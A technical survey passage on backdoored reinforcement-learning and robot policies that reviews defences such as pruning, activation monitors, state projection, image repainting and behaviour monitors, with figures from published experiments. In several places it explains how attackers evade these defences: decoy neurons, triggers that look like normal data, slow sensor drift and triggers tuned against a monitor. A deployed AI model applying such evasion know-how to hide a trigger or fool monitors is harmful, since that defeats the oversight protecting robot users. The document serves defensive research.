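There is some evidence that these results hold for behavioural cloning. The policies in all the two-player games above learned by imitating a mixture of normal and failing episodes. In *Plan2Cleanse*, the mixture was 2,000 normal episodes and 500 poisoned ones, which is close to cloning from a poisoned dataset. But the trigger was always an opponent's behaviour, and the attacker controlled the whole training set. It is less clear that the results hold when the trigger is a false sensor reading or a mark in a camera image.

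Cloning also produces no value network for BIRD to search with. Chen and colleagues discuss a version of BIRD that doesn't need one. Alternatively, a developer could fit a value network to the dataset afterwards and use it only for the search, so its false values never influence the policy. For vision-language-action models, *TrustVLA* (2026) instead looks for the trigger in the camera image while the robot works and masks it, which avoids the problem.

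Offline reinforcement learning does usually produce a value network, but BIRD may find little in it. BIRD assumes that the attacker paid a very high false reward. BAFFLE's false reward is only at the 75th percentile of the dataset, and its poisoned records seem to keep the ordinary next state. Suppose a walking robot normally earns 3.6 points per step, the false reward is 4.5, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The value of an ordinary state is then 3.6 / (1 − 0.99) = 360. The value of the harmful action with the trigger present is

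4.5 + 0.99 × 360 = 360.9

The trigger raises the estimate by 0.25%. A false reading that makes the robot seem to run faster could easily raise the estimate more, and BIRD would then recover that reading instead of the trigger.

Conservative training doesn't make the trigger easier to find, because CQL doesn't penalize a harmful action that appears with the trigger in the data. BIRD also tests altered observations that may be unlike anything in the dataset, where value estimates can be badly wrong. A pattern that exploits such an error could make a clean policy fail too, causing a false alarm.

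BIRD's threshold is another obstacle because many offline policies are mediocre. The next table applies the threshold to the poisoned Walker2D policies of Gong and colleagues. It assumes that the scale for φ runs from 137, the return of the policy trained to fail, to 3,596, the return of the best clean policy. It also assumes that the recovered trigger is perfect and reduces the return to 137.

| Algorithm | Return without the trigger | Lowest possible φ |
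|---|---|---|
| CQL | 3,507 | −0.97 |
| AWAC | 3,278 | −0.91 |
| TD3+BC | 2,946 | −0.81 |
| BCQ | 2,883 | −0.79 |
| BEAR | 2,667 | −0.73 |
| IQL | 1,629 | −0.43 |
| PLAS-P | 1,048 | −0.26 |
| Behavioural cloning | 835 | −0.20 |
| SAC-off | 756 | −0.18 |

Only the first two policies could reach −0.9. Chen and colleagues say that weaker policies need a different threshold. One solution would be to divide by the policy's own return, but this would also magnify the random variation in a poor policy's scores.

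A search based on real return, like the tree search, avoids the value network. A developer could treat false sensor readings as the opponent's moves. Walker2D has 17 readings, so there are 680 ways to choose three. With ten possible values for each reading, that makes 680,000 candidates, which a fast simulator could handle. But many of these combinations would probably make a clean policy fall too, since it would be acting on false information.

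The dataset could narrow the search. If the policy learned the trigger from poisoned records, those records contain it, and a developer who still has them could test combinations of values that recur unusually often. The developer would insert each combination into the simulated robot's observations for about twenty steps and look for one that causes far more harm than similar combinations do. Nobody seems to have tried this either.

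Once the developer has the trigger, the repair may not need online training, since the masking records of Wang and colleagues often suppressed a backdoor offline. A test of the repair should present the trigger repeatedly, because in their experiments deleting the masking records increased the damage by 23 percentage points on average when the trigger appeared once for ten steps, but by 58 points when it appeared on every tenth step throughout the episode.

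## Does pruning neurons or monitoring activations stop the trigger?

A developer who can't find the trigger can still prune the network or monitor its activations, using only clean data. Pruning removes neurons that are barely active on clean data, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. Monitoring flags activation patterns that are rare on clean data. Pruning has worked well on image classifiers, but there is little evidence that it works on policies. Monitoring has had better results so far, but mostly against attackers who weren't trying to evade it.

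### How fine-pruning works

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, built on the finding that backdoored classifiers can contain neurons that are silent on clean inputs and become active when the trigger appears. Their method has four steps:

1. Run clean data through the network and record each neuron's average activation.
2. Remove the neuron with the lowest average, then the next lowest, and so on.
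3. Stop when accuracy on clean data has dropped by a set amount, such as 4%.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

"Fine-Pruning" tested pruning on a face recogniser triggered by a pair of sunglasses, a recogniser of spoken digits triggered by a noise pattern, and a traffic sign detector triggered by a sticky note. Only the last convolutional layer of each network was pruned. The first neurons removed made no difference because they responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs. The backdoor success rate dropped sharply only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were gone, while accuracy on clean inputs held up. Further pruning then reduced that accuracy. A developer without the trigger can't observe the drop in backdoor success, so they have to keep pruning until accuracy on clean inputs suffers.

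| Attack success rate | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 44% | 13% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 92% | 35% | 29% |

The full method lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. It was least effective on traffic signs, where any wrong answer from the network counted as a successful attack. That backdoor is the most similar to BAFFLE's, since neither has a single target output.

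### One network where pruning works and one where it doesn't

Suppose a small controller keeps a robot upright. Its input x is the robot's lean, positive when it leans forward, and the correct torque is −x. A second input, z, is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The hidden layer has three ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and output zero for negative ones. In one version of the network, the trigger has a neuron to itself:

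h₁ = ReLU(x),  h₂ = ReLU(−x),  h₃ = ReLU(z),  torque = h₂ − h₁ + 4h₃

In the other version, the trigger acts through a neuron that also corrects backward leans, and the third neuron does nothing:

h₁ = ReLU(x),  h₂ = ReLU(−x + 5z),  h₃ = 0,  torque = h₂ − h₁

If the clean data contain leans of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, the average activations of h₁, h₂ and h₃ are 1.2, 0.6 and 0 in both networks. The developer therefore removes h₃ first and h₂ next, and can't tell from the averages which network they have.

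| Network | Neurons removed | Lean 1, no trigger (correct: −1) | Lean 1, with trigger (correct: −1) | Lean −2, no trigger (correct: 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate neuron | None | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Separate neuron | h₃ | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Shared neuron | None | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Shared neuron | h₃ | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Shared neuron | h₃ and h₂ | −1 | −1 | 0 |

If the backdoor has its own neuron, pruning that neuron removes the backdoor without harming the robot's normal behavior. If the backdoor shares a neuron with normal behavior, removing h₃ leaves the backdoor in place, and removing h₂ eliminates both the backdoor and the robot's ability to correct a backward lean.

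Fine-tuning could repair that damage. If training changed h₁ to ReLU(x + 3) and the torque to 3 − h₁, the robot would again respond correctly to every lean above −3, and the trigger could no longer affect the output. But a developer who follows the stopping rule wouldn't remove h₂, because doing so ruins the clean performance. Fine-tuning with h₂ in place doesn't help, because the trigger's weight of 5 gets no gradient from clean data.

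### How a backdoor ends up in shared neurons

An attacker who controls training can force the backdoor to share neurons with the clean task. Liu and colleagues trained a clean network, removed its least active neurons, trained the backdoor into the remaining ones, and then restored the removed neurons as decoys. A defender who prunes this network removes the decoys first. In the face recogniser, pruning disabled the backdoor only after clean accuracy had fallen below 23%.

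Pruning followed by fine-tuning still reduced the attack's success rate to 0% for faces and spoken digits and to 37% for traffic signs. Liu and colleagues explain that shared neurons are active on clean data, so fine-tuning changes their weights. This works better for images than for the toy controller because the pixels that carry the trigger also have nonzero values in ordinary photographs. BAFFLE's velocity readings are also nonzero in ordinary data, yet clean fine-tuning barely weakened that backdoor. Pruning first might help by introducing errors for fine-tuning to correct, but this is a conjecture.

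A data supplier can't rearrange a network in this way, but poisoned data may produce the same result. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) tested pruning on spiking classifiers, whose neurons communicate in pulses. The attack added a trigger to training examples without changing their labels. The researchers pruned the least active neurons of the penultimate layer until clean accuracy had dropped by four percentage points. The attack success rate didn't change in three of the tested combinations of dataset and network. The largest drop elsewhere was 28 points, with a standard error of 27, so it may have been due to chance. The paper's explanation is that when the labels are correct, a network learns the trigger using the neurons that already recognise the class, so no neuron serves only the backdoor.

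Kalra and colleagues put a red square on correctly labelled driving frames. Shared neurons could come to encode that square for the same reason, though nobody has tested this.

### Do control networks have neurons to spare?

A common Walker2D policy has two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, or about 72,000 weights. That is tiny for a neural network, but each layer is as wide as the 256-channel layer that Liu and colleagues pruned in their speech recogniser. The policy probably doesn't need all those neurons to turn 17 readings into 6 torques, so some may well be free to respond to a trigger. This is an inference, since nobody seems to have measured unused neurons in backdoored control policies.

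*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* proves a theorem about an attacker who takes over one path of neurons through a trained policy. Without the trigger, the altered policy earns the same expected return as the clean policy with that path pruned. The smaller the weights on the path, the less return the policy can lose. An attacker can therefore take over a path with small weights with little loss of return, and a developer could remove the same path with equally little loss. But the theorem doesn't establish that trained policies contain such paths, or that training on poisoned data would use them. BIRD's neuron resets show that game-playing policies can recover from such losses after retraining, but BIRD needs a recovered trigger to choose which neurons to reset.

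BAFFLE's trigger may not need spare neurons. The neurons that process its three velocity readings are active at every step, and a backdoor that responds to the combination of those readings could easily use some of them.

Ranking neurons by average activation is also riskier for a robot than for a classifier. Suppose one neuron helps the robot recover from a stumble, and its activation is 2 in 1% of steps and 0 in the rest. Its average is 0.02, so the developer would prune it before a neuron whose activation is always 0.1. The robot might then walk well but fail to recover when it stumbles. If neurons can have negative outputs, variance would be a better guide than the average, because an active neuron's positive and negative outputs can cancel out.

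### Pruning tests on robot policies

Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested pruning on vision-language-action models in *State Backdoor*. Their trigger is the robot arm's joint position at the start of a task, which a maintenance technician could set. They poisoned 10% of the demonstrations by adding this starting position and reversing the sign of every action. The attacker needs no access to the victim's training, so the setting resembles that of a developer who downloads data.

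The attack success rate stayed above 90% at every pruning level from 0% to 10% of the neurons, while the robot became worse at its normal tasks. The researchers concluded that further pruning would be impractical and that fine-pruning fails against their attack.

The test is weaker evidence than it seems. Guo and colleagues describe fine-pruning as removing neurons with large weights, whereas the original method removes neurons with low activations. Neurons with large weights often matter for the normal task, which could explain why normal performance suffered so early. In the original fine-pruning experiments, the backdoor failed only after more than two-thirds of a layer had been removed. Guo and colleagues also count the attack as successful whenever the robot fails its task, so pruning that impairs the robot's performance can keep the measured attack success rate high even if it weakens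 the backdoor.

No one seems to have published a pruning test for policies trained by offline reinforcement learning. Gong and colleagues tested clean fine-tuning and three detection methods in their main experiments, but not pruning. Zhao and colleagues tested no removal method, and Wang and colleagues' experiments concern unlearning. Because the trigger in the BAFFLE policies is known, researchers could record every neuron's activation with and without it and count the neurons that respond only to the trigger. If there are none, pruning quiet neurons has little chance of working.

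### An alarm based on activations

Monitoring doesn't depend on the trigger having its own neurons. Vyas and colleagues built a monitor for the lava grid world, where the lava cross was the trigger. The agent sees seven squares ahead and three to each side. They trained one benign and one backdoored agent online for 60 million frames with PPO, a standard algorithm.

They first compared the 256 neurons of the backdoored agent's policy network when the trigger was in view and when the goal was. Many neurons responded differently, and the differences were statistically significant. The monitor itself uses only clean runs:

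1. Record the neurons' activations over 10,000 episodes without the trigger.
2. For each neuron, set a normal range, for instance from the 2nd to the 98th percentile.
3. During operation, count the neurons that are outside their ranges.
4. Raise an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold.

Each neuron's activation falls outside the range between its 2nd and 98th percentiles in 4% of clean observations. In a layer of 256 neurons, about ten would be outside their ranges at a typical moment, so the threshold for raising an alarm has to allow for that. Vyas and colleagues tried nine combinations of percentiles and 80 thresholds. The best version detected 92% of the episodes with a trigger and raised a false alarm in 3% of those without one, for an F1 score of 0.94.

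The F1 score applies when triggered and clean episodes are about equally common. If only one episode in 1,000 contained the trigger, the same monitor would raise about 33 false alarms for every correct one. Choosing the best version also required triggered episodes, which a real defender doesn't have. This may not matter much, since most of the nine combinations separated triggered from clean episodes well. A defender could instead set the threshold by the false alarm rate they are willing to accept.

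Timing may be a bigger problem. The 1,000 trigger episodes produced only 3,219 activation records, or about three per episode. An alarm would have to come within a few steps to keep the agent out of the lava, but the published rates are for whole episodes. The evidence is also limited to one backdoored agent in one simple game, and no attacker tried to keep the activations normal.

### Why an input filter can miss what activations reveal

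Vyas and colleagues also tested state projection, which finds the directions along which clean observations vary and discards the rest of each new observation. In Breakout, it removed a white square in the corner of the screen, which never occurs in clean play. It didn't remove their missing-tile trigger, because tiles disappear throughout the game and a missing tile therefore lies within the directions that the method keeps. Keeping more or fewer directions barely helped, and running the method took several days, longer than training the agent.

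A policy's activations contain information that the observation alone doesn't. In most policy networks, the output depends on the observation only through the last hidden layer, h:

action = W·h + b

Here W and b are fixed weights, so two observations that produce the same h produce the same action. A trigger that changes the action must therefore change h, even if the trigger looks ordinary on the screen.

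But the changed activations aren't always unusual. In the shared-neuron controller above, h₂ never exceeds 2 on clean data. With the trigger and a lean of 1, it reaches 4, so a range check would catch it. If the trigger's weight were 3 instead of 5, h₂ would be 2, which is within its range, and the torque would still push the robot the wrong way. A monitor would then have to detect that h₁ and h₂ are both active, which never happens on clean data. An attacker could also make the triggered activations match those of a different but normal situation, such as a car braking for a red light. Only a monitor that also checked the actual situation could detect the difference.

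The filter failed in Breakout and the monitor succeeded in the lava world, so these experiments don't compare the two on the same trigger. Monitoring activations is different from watching a policy's action probabilities, which is what Yu and colleagues do, and from activation clustering, which filters a dataset.

### Monitoring large robot models

A robot model that takes instructions will encounter tasks that weren't in the clean runs, and a new task can produce unusual activations without any trigger. *TMT* (2026) describes a monitor designed for this problem. It protects models that represent their inputs as tokens, which are lists of numbers that pass through many layers. The monitor has two parts, either of which can raise an alarm. One learns what the tokens look like when they enter the network in clean runs. The other learns to predict how they change from one layer to the next,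 and a large prediction error counts as suspicious.

The researchers fitted the monitor on three simulated tasks and tested it on others from the same collection.

| Attack | Trigger | Triggered runs detected | Clean runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | White patch in the image | 100% | 0.6% |
| GoBA | A particular box in the scene | 83.4% | 8.6% |
| DropVLA | The word "carefully" and a red dot | 73.6% | 0% |

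The perfect detection score for BadVLA isn't surprising, because that attack deliberately trains the model to represent triggered and clean images differently. GoBA poisons demonstrations, and DropVLA changes the recorded actions in them. Both are closer to what a data supplier could do and were harder to detect.

The figures also depend on the monitor having already caught and confirmed a triggered run on a familiar task, because it chooses which pair of layers to watch only after that. The part that watches the layers detected more of the GoBA and DropVLA triggers on new tasks, while the part that checks incoming tokens detected more on familiar ones. An attack that never appeared during a familiar task would therefore be harder to catch.

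*TMT* offers a repair that needs no clean reference model once a developer can reproduce the trigger. The developer runs the same scene with and without the trigger, and trains the model to respond to both with the action it originally chose without the trigger. Task success rose to between 92.2% and 95.5% with the trigger present and changed by at most 2.2% without it.

### Repainting suspicious parts of the image

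An alarm tells the robot to stop, but the task remains undone. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, try to remove the trigger from the camera image so that the robot can carry on. They found that a trigger hardly affects the early layers of the image network, but that in deeper layers it draws attention away from the objects needed for the task. Attention is the weight the network gives to each part of its input. Their method, Bera, uses this in four steps:

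1. Divide the image into patches and compute a token for each, then flag tokens that are far from those in successful clean runs, measured by Mahalanobis distance.
2. Find the group of patches that receives the most attention in the deeper layers.
3. Mask the patches that meet both conditions.
4. Fill the gaps with a separate network that reconstructs images from their surroundings, and give the result to the robot policy.

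The developer doesn't have to retrain the robot policy but must train the reconstruction network on images from the robot's own tasks. Li and colleagues tested Bera on real robots with two models and four tasks. The trigger was a checkerboard that covered 10% of the view. Each cell in the next table is based on 30 trials.

| Model and task | Clean success: before / with Bera | Attack success: before / with Bera |
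|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, grasp a can | 93% / 90% | 97% / 7% |
| OpenVLA, lift a cube | 77% / 73% | 93% / 3% |
| OpenVLA, extract a tissue | 73% / 70% | 93% / 3% |
| OpenVLA, shake hands | 87% / 87% | 90% / 7% |
| DexGraspVLA, grasp a can | 93% / 90% | 97% / 3% |
| DexGraspVLA, lift a cube | 87% / 87% | 90% / 10% |
| DexGraspVLA, extract a tissue | 77% / 77% | 93% / 13% |
| DexGraspVLA, shake hands | 93% / 90% | 93% / 7% |

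On clean images, success never fell by more than one trial in 30. Over all 240 clean trials, it fell from 85% to 83%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The robot can still fail its task when a defence prevents the attacker's action. With DexGraspVLA and the trigger in view, the robot completed its task in 74% of trials after reconstruction, compared with 88% on clean images without a defence. It performed the attacker's action in 8% of the triggered trials, so it apparently did neither in about 18%. With the best rival method, which masks random parts of the image, the robot completed its task in 34% of trials.

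Both the detection and the image reconstruction contributed. Li and colleagues scored each version by averaging its clean success rate with the share of attacks it prevented. The full method scored 87.5. The score fell to 57.5 without the distance check, to 78.8 without the attention check, and to 68.3 when they set the suspicious tokens to zero instead of reconstructing the image.

Bera was less effective when the trigger was a red bottle cap, which fits naturally into a scene with a drinks can. The cap is the visual equivalent of an in-distribution trigger, and its token is probably less unusual than a checkerboard's. Reconstruction could also erase something unusual but real from the image, such as a person's hand in the robot's path, and the published trials don't measure that risk.

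Bera would presumably fail against a trigger outside the image, such as Guo and colleagues' joint-position trigger, because no patch of the image contains it. Guo and colleagues tried another image defence, compression, against this trigger. At 50% image quality, the attack still succeeded 86% of the time, while the robot's normal performance dropped considerably.

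## Can a policy that may still contain a backdoor be used safely?

A developer who can neither rule out a backdoor nor remove it can still add safeguards that leave the policy itself unchanged. Some clean each observation before it reaches the policy, and others monitor the policy's behaviour and override suspicious actions. Almost all the evidence on these safeguards comes from policies trained online and from robot models trained by imitation. The only published test on policies trained by offline reinforcement learning seems to be Gong and colleagues' test of state projection against BAFFLE.

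### Deleting the directions in which normal states don't vary

Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced state projection. It works as follows:

1. Run the suspect policy in an environment without the trigger and record the states.
2. Compute the average state μ and the directions in which the states vary most.
3. Keep the top d directions, which form the "safe subspace", as the columns of a matrix U.
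4. During operation, replace each observation s with ŝ = μ + UUᵀ(s − μ).

The formula keeps the part of the observation that lies along the safe directions and replaces the rest with its average. This removes the trigger if it lies entirely in the discarded directions, as Bharti and colleagues assume.

Suppose a robot has two readings that are always equal in clean data. The diagonal is then the only safe direction, so projection replaces both readings with their average. The table shows what happens to three triggers when the true state is (3, 3).

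| What the trigger does | Observation with the trigger | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 2 to the first reading and subtracts 2 from the second | (5, 1) | (3, 3) |
| Sets the first reading to 5 | (5, 3) | (4, 4) |
| Sets both readings to 5 | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |

Only the trigger that shifts the readings in opposite directions satisfies the assumption. A trigger that raises one reading is similar to the one used by Zhao and colleagues. Projection makes the readings match again, which might disable that backdoor, but the policy would then act on a slightly wrong state. Nobody seems to have tested this. Setting both readings to 5 produces an in-distribution trigger. Because (5, 5) could occur naturally, it lies along the safe direction, and projection leaves it unchanged.

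Projection can also leave a state unchanged even though it never occurs in clean data. Suppose two joints swing out of step, so that their readings trace a circle. The readings vary equally in every direction, so projection discards nothing and leaves even the centre of the circle unchanged, although the centre never occurs in clean data. The median velocities in BAFFLE's trigger could lie near such a centre, which may be why projection weakened that backdoor without removing it.

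### What the guarantee covers

If the assumption holds, Bharti and colleagues can bound how much return the attacker takes away. Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *ORAN-DEFEND*, restate the bound as

best return − return under attack ≤ L/(1 − γ)² · √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + estimation error

Both returns are discounted. L limits how quickly the policy's output can change with its input, D is the number of values in an observation, and each λ is the variance of normal states in one discarded direction. The first term accounts for the return lost by deleting ordinary information. The estimation error shrinks as the developer records more clean states.

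The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000, whereas the discounted return can't exceed 100 if each reward is at most 1. The bound is therefore uninformative unless the discarded directions contain almost no normal variation. To limit the estimation error to ε, the developer needs a number of clean states proportional to D/((1 − γ)⁴ε²). An Atari observation usually consists of four frames of 84×84 pixels, so D = 28,224, and limiting the error to 10 would require about 28 billion clean states, ignoring constant factors.

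In Breakout, Vyas and colleagues used 32,768 states and kept 20,000 directions, which neutralised the white-square trigger while preserving the agent's performance. Projection can therefore work with far less data than the theorem requires, but the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

In other tests, projection greatly reduced clean return. Yu and colleagues measured a drop from 445 to 212 in Breakout, from 722 to 282 in Space Invaders and from 1,663 to 902 in Seaquest, much like the losses in the *BIRD* experiments. In a timing test, they gave projection only ten clean episodes, or at most 20,000 states. If they used the same amount of data when measuring the scores, a shortage of clean states may explain part of the loss. Projection also made 1,000 Atari episodes take more than five times as long to run.

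### Projection in a mobile phone network

Uddin and colleagues applied projection to mobile network controllers, which operators increasingly buy from outside suppliers. The controller observes eight measurements, such as signal strength and error rate, at each of the last 20 time steps, for a total of 160 values. It then chooses between an action that maintains service and one that degrades it. The researchers planted backdoors with four published attacks, estimated the safe subspace from 2,048 clean states and kept 20 directions.

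When the trigger lay entirely in the other 140 directions, projection restored all the lost return for every attack. This result follows almost directly from the algebra, because the researchers built the triggers to satisfy the assumption.

Recovery stayed at 100% with as few as eight clean samples, which the paper calls states in one place and episodes in others. If these are states, they span at most seven directions after subtracting the average, so projection would delete nearly everything else. The policy could still score 100% in this task because maintaining service is always the right choice, so it needs almost no information to choose correctly. A walking robot needs much more information, so the result is weak evidence of how much clean data a robot would require.

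Uddin and colleagues then removed that restriction on how the triggers could alter the measurements. They also tried an autoencoder, a network that compresses each observation to 24 numbers and reconstructs it. The autoencoder learns from clean data alone and can represent curved patterns that projection can't.

| Attack | Share of the trigger's length in discarded directions | Return recovered by projection | Return recovered by the autoencoder |
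|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

Recovery falls faster than the share of the trigger's length that lies in the discarded directions, because perpendicular lengths combine by Pythagoras' theorem. When that share is 67.4%, the part left in the safe subspace still has 74% of the trigger's original length. The autoencoder did much better, but on a task where the right action never changes.

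The size of the discarded part can also be used to detect triggers. Uddin and colleagues raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold, set so that 1% of clean states exceed it. The size separated triggered from clean observations almost perfectly when the trigger lay in the discarded directions, but did little better than chance for the last three attacks in the table.

To estimate the safe subspace, a developer needs calibration data from a trusted source, even if the training data came from an untrusted one. Uddin and colleagues tested something similar to reusing a poisoned training dataset by letting triggered observations make up 10% of the calibration data. Recovery for BadRL in the unrestricted test fell from 99.9% to zero, because the trigger's direction now counted as normal. Triggers confined to the discarded directions could still be removed.

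### Replacing a suspect observation with a prediction

Projection does not use the previous state or action. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Recover Triggered States*, train a network to predict each state from the previous state and action. If the observation differs from the prediction by more than a threshold, the policy receives the prediction instead. A trigger that suddenly overwrites a sensor reading should cause such a difference.

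The method needed 50,000 clean steps on Hopper. The researchers tested two versions of the prediction network on two backdoored policies, which scored 1,523 and 2,994 without an attack. One version learned only to predict states accurately, while the other also learned to predict states that lead the policy to take the same action as in the real state.

| Policy and trigger | No defence | Network trained on states | Network trained on states and actions |
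|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker policy, one step in every 20 | 1,247 | 1,526 | 1,516 |
| Weaker policy, two consecutive steps in every 20 | 112 | 113 | 1,341 |
| Stronger policy, one step in every 20 | 998 | 2,214 | 3,113 |
| Stronger policy, two consecutive steps in every 20 | 64 | 679 | 3,085 |

For the stronger policy, training on actions raised the average error in the predicted states from 0.41 to 0.63, but reduced the error in the policy's actions from 0.70 to 0.39. This mattered most with two triggered steps in a row, because the network had to make the second prediction from the first.

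A longer attack would be harder to survive. Gong and colleagues used triggers lasting twenty steps, during which the robot would have to move on predictions alone. An error that grew by 20% at each step would be 38 times as large after twenty steps. Chen and colleagues tested no more than two steps in a row. They don't report a false alarm rate or the return when the defence runs without an attack. Although they describe the threat as a poisoned offline dataset, they trained the policies online.

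They also don't establish what happens when a trigger is consistent with the environment's dynamics. An opponent's legal move, or a marker that comes into view as a robot turns a corner, needn't contradict earlier observations. An attacker who knows the defence might also shift a reading slowly, keeping each change below the threshold. The network would then base each new prediction on a false state.

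### Monitoring behaviour

Monitors check for signs that a trigger has already taken effect. Yu and colleagues' BehaviorGuard checks the probabilities of the policy's actions. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) checks each action together with the history that led to it. *TMT* describes a monitor for the internal signals of vision-language-action models. These monitors differ greatly in how much they require of the developer.

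| Monitor | Clean data | False alarms | Delay | Test against an attacker who knows the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 1,000 episodes | 5% of clean steps exceed the threshold, but an override needs five in a row | At least five steps | None |
| Guo and Huang | 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps | About 10% of steps | Possible at the first triggered step | Two, both in favour of the monitor |
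| *TMT* | Runs of three tasks | 0% to 8.6% of runs on new tasks | 0 to 5.7 policy queries on average | None |

### Unusual action probabilities

BehaviorGuard first records the average probability μₖ of each action k in clean runs, and its standard deviation σₖ. At every later step, it compares the current probabilities pₖ with these figures:

drift = ½ · Σₖ ((pₖ − μₖ)/σₖ)²

Suppose a car can brake or accelerate, and the probability its policy gives to braking is normally 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If that probability is 0.2 at some step, the probabilities of both actions are one standard deviation from their averages, and the drift is 1. If a trigger raises the probability of braking to 0.9, both are eight standard deviations away, and the drift is 64.

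The method scores a whole run by combining its average drift with a tail statistic, the share of steps whose drift is rare in clean runs. It flags any run that scores higher than 95% of clean runs, so it also flags about one clean run in twenty. Yu and colleagues report good separation on four Atari games. They argue that a backdoor shifts the probabilities slightly even without the trigger. To detect that shift, however, a developer would need baseline figures from a clean policy, because figures from the suspect policy would already include it.

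The drift score does not account for the situation. If a car in city traffic brakes half the time, and its probability of braking alternates between 0 and 1, an attacker's sudden braking has a drift of 1 and looks normal. Yu and colleagues do not address attackers who minimise drift, or continuous actions, which walking robots would need. They leave both to future work.

The monitor starts overriding actions at the fifth suspicious step in a row, and from then on it replaces each suspicious action with probability one half. If a trigger lasts twenty steps and the monitor flags all of them, the first four harmful actions go ahead, as do about eight of the remaining sixteen. The replacement is the most common action at the same time step in clean runs, whatever the current situation, so a walking robot could be given an action suited to a different part of its stride.

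Although the method lets half of the suspicious actions through, the reported recovery is almost complete. With the trigger present, the defense raised the Breakout score from 33 to 518, compared with 445 for the undefended policy without the trigger. In Seaquest, it raised the score from 141 to 1,656, compared with 1,663 for the undefended policy without the trigger. Trigger-free scores did not fall in any of the four games. It is hard to see why the method works so well, and the results need independent replication before anyone relies on them for a robot.

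### Unfamiliar histories

PolicyGuard needs only the observations and actions, not the policy's weights or probabilities. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that reports how uncertain it is about each prediction. A recurrent network first summarises the history up to the current action as a point x. Leaving out one correction term, the uncertainty at x is

uncertainty(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, Z) · K⁻¹ · k(Z, x)

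Here Z is a set of reference points learned from clean runs, k measures similarity, and K holds the similarities among the reference points. With a single reference point and the similarity e^(−distance²/2), the uncertainty is 0 at the point itself, 0.63 at distance 1 and 0.98 at distance 2. A high value means the clean runs contained nothing similar.

The model takes complete episodes as input, but a monitor has to work partway through one. Guo and Huang therefore attach the endings of recorded clean episodes to the current history, calculate the uncertainty for each combination and average the middle half of the results. They also prove that triggered steps have higher uncertainty on average than clean ones. The proof assumes that triggered steps lie farther from the reference points, so it doesn't cover a trigger that produces familiar behaviour.

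In tests on seven games, a randomly chosen triggered step had a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one about 86% of the time. Against the Q-Incept attack on Pong, the monitor caught 75% of triggered steps and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones. An episode of 1,000 clean steps would therefore produce about 100 false alarms. Waiting for several flags in a row reduces false alarms but delays the response. The next table applies the Pong figures and assumes that errors at different steps are independent.

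| Flags in a row before an alarm | False alarms per 1,000 clean steps | Chance of an alarm within four triggered steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 99.6% |
| 2 | 10 | 85% |
| 3 | 1 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 32% |

Real errors tend to cluster, because consecutive steps are similar, so waiting would probably remove fewer false alarms than this.

Guo and Huang also tested attackers who know the monitor. In two-player games, the attacker chose harmful actions close enough to normal ones to keep the uncertainty at its usual level. The policy didn't learn the backdoor until more than 40% of the training was poisoned. Beyond that, its normal performance dropped and the uncertainty rose well above the clean level. In Breakout, the attacker designed a visual trigger to lower the uncertainty, but the monitor still separated triggered from clean steps nearly as well once the researchers refitted it. These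 results are encouraging, but an attacker who optimised against the refitted monitor might do better.

### Robot models on unfamiliar tasks

On tasks missing from the clean runs, the detection rate and speed of the monitor in *TMT* both varied by attack. It raised the alarm immediately for BadVLA, after an average of 0.28 policy queries for GoBA, and after an average of 5.7 for DropVLA. Each query produces a short sequence of actions, and the averages exclude runs that the monitor missed.

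The monitor was more reliable when it had clean runs of every task. It caught 95.4% of GoBA runs and raised false alarms in 0.6% of clean runs, compared with 83.4% and 8.6% on new tasks. For DropVLA, detection rose from 73.6% to 100%, with false alarms in 1.25% of clean runs.

New tasks also make it hard to choose an alarm threshold. STRIP, an older detector that checks how predictions change when the input is disturbed, gave triggered GoBA runs a higher score than clean ones 94% of the time. But with a threshold chosen on familiar tasks, it caught only 4% of the triggered runs.

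On a real robot arm, the researchers fitted the monitor on two tasks and tested it on two others, with 30 runs per task. It caught every GoBA run without a false alarm. RND, a simple novelty detector, did the same, although it had caught fewer than 1% of GoBA runs on new tasks in simulation. This suggests that the real-robot test was easier. With so few runs, the true false alarm rate could be 5% or more.

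If the developer can reproduce the trigger after an alarm, the retraining method in *TMT* can restore nearly all of the lost task success. But the method requires carrying out the same actions in matching scenes with and without the trigger, which is much easier in a simulator than on a real robot.

### What should happen after an alarm?

An alarm helps only if there is a better option than following the policy. Guo and Huang leave the response to the developer and suggest a safe default action. A robot arm can usually stop and wait for a person, but a robot in mid-stride may fall if it stops, and a car that brakes on a motorway may cause a crash. Even where stopping is safe, an attacker can keep the machine from working by showing the trigger repeatedly.

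The time available to respond varies just as much. Guo and Huang found that backdoored agents typically failed only after at least seven consecutive harmful steps in Atari games, and ten in simulated two-player robot games. In the Hopper test by Chen and colleagues, triggering two consecutive steps in every twenty cut the stronger policy's score from 2,994 to 64. BehaviorGuard's five-step wait might be acceptable in the Atari games, but it would be too long for the hopping robot.

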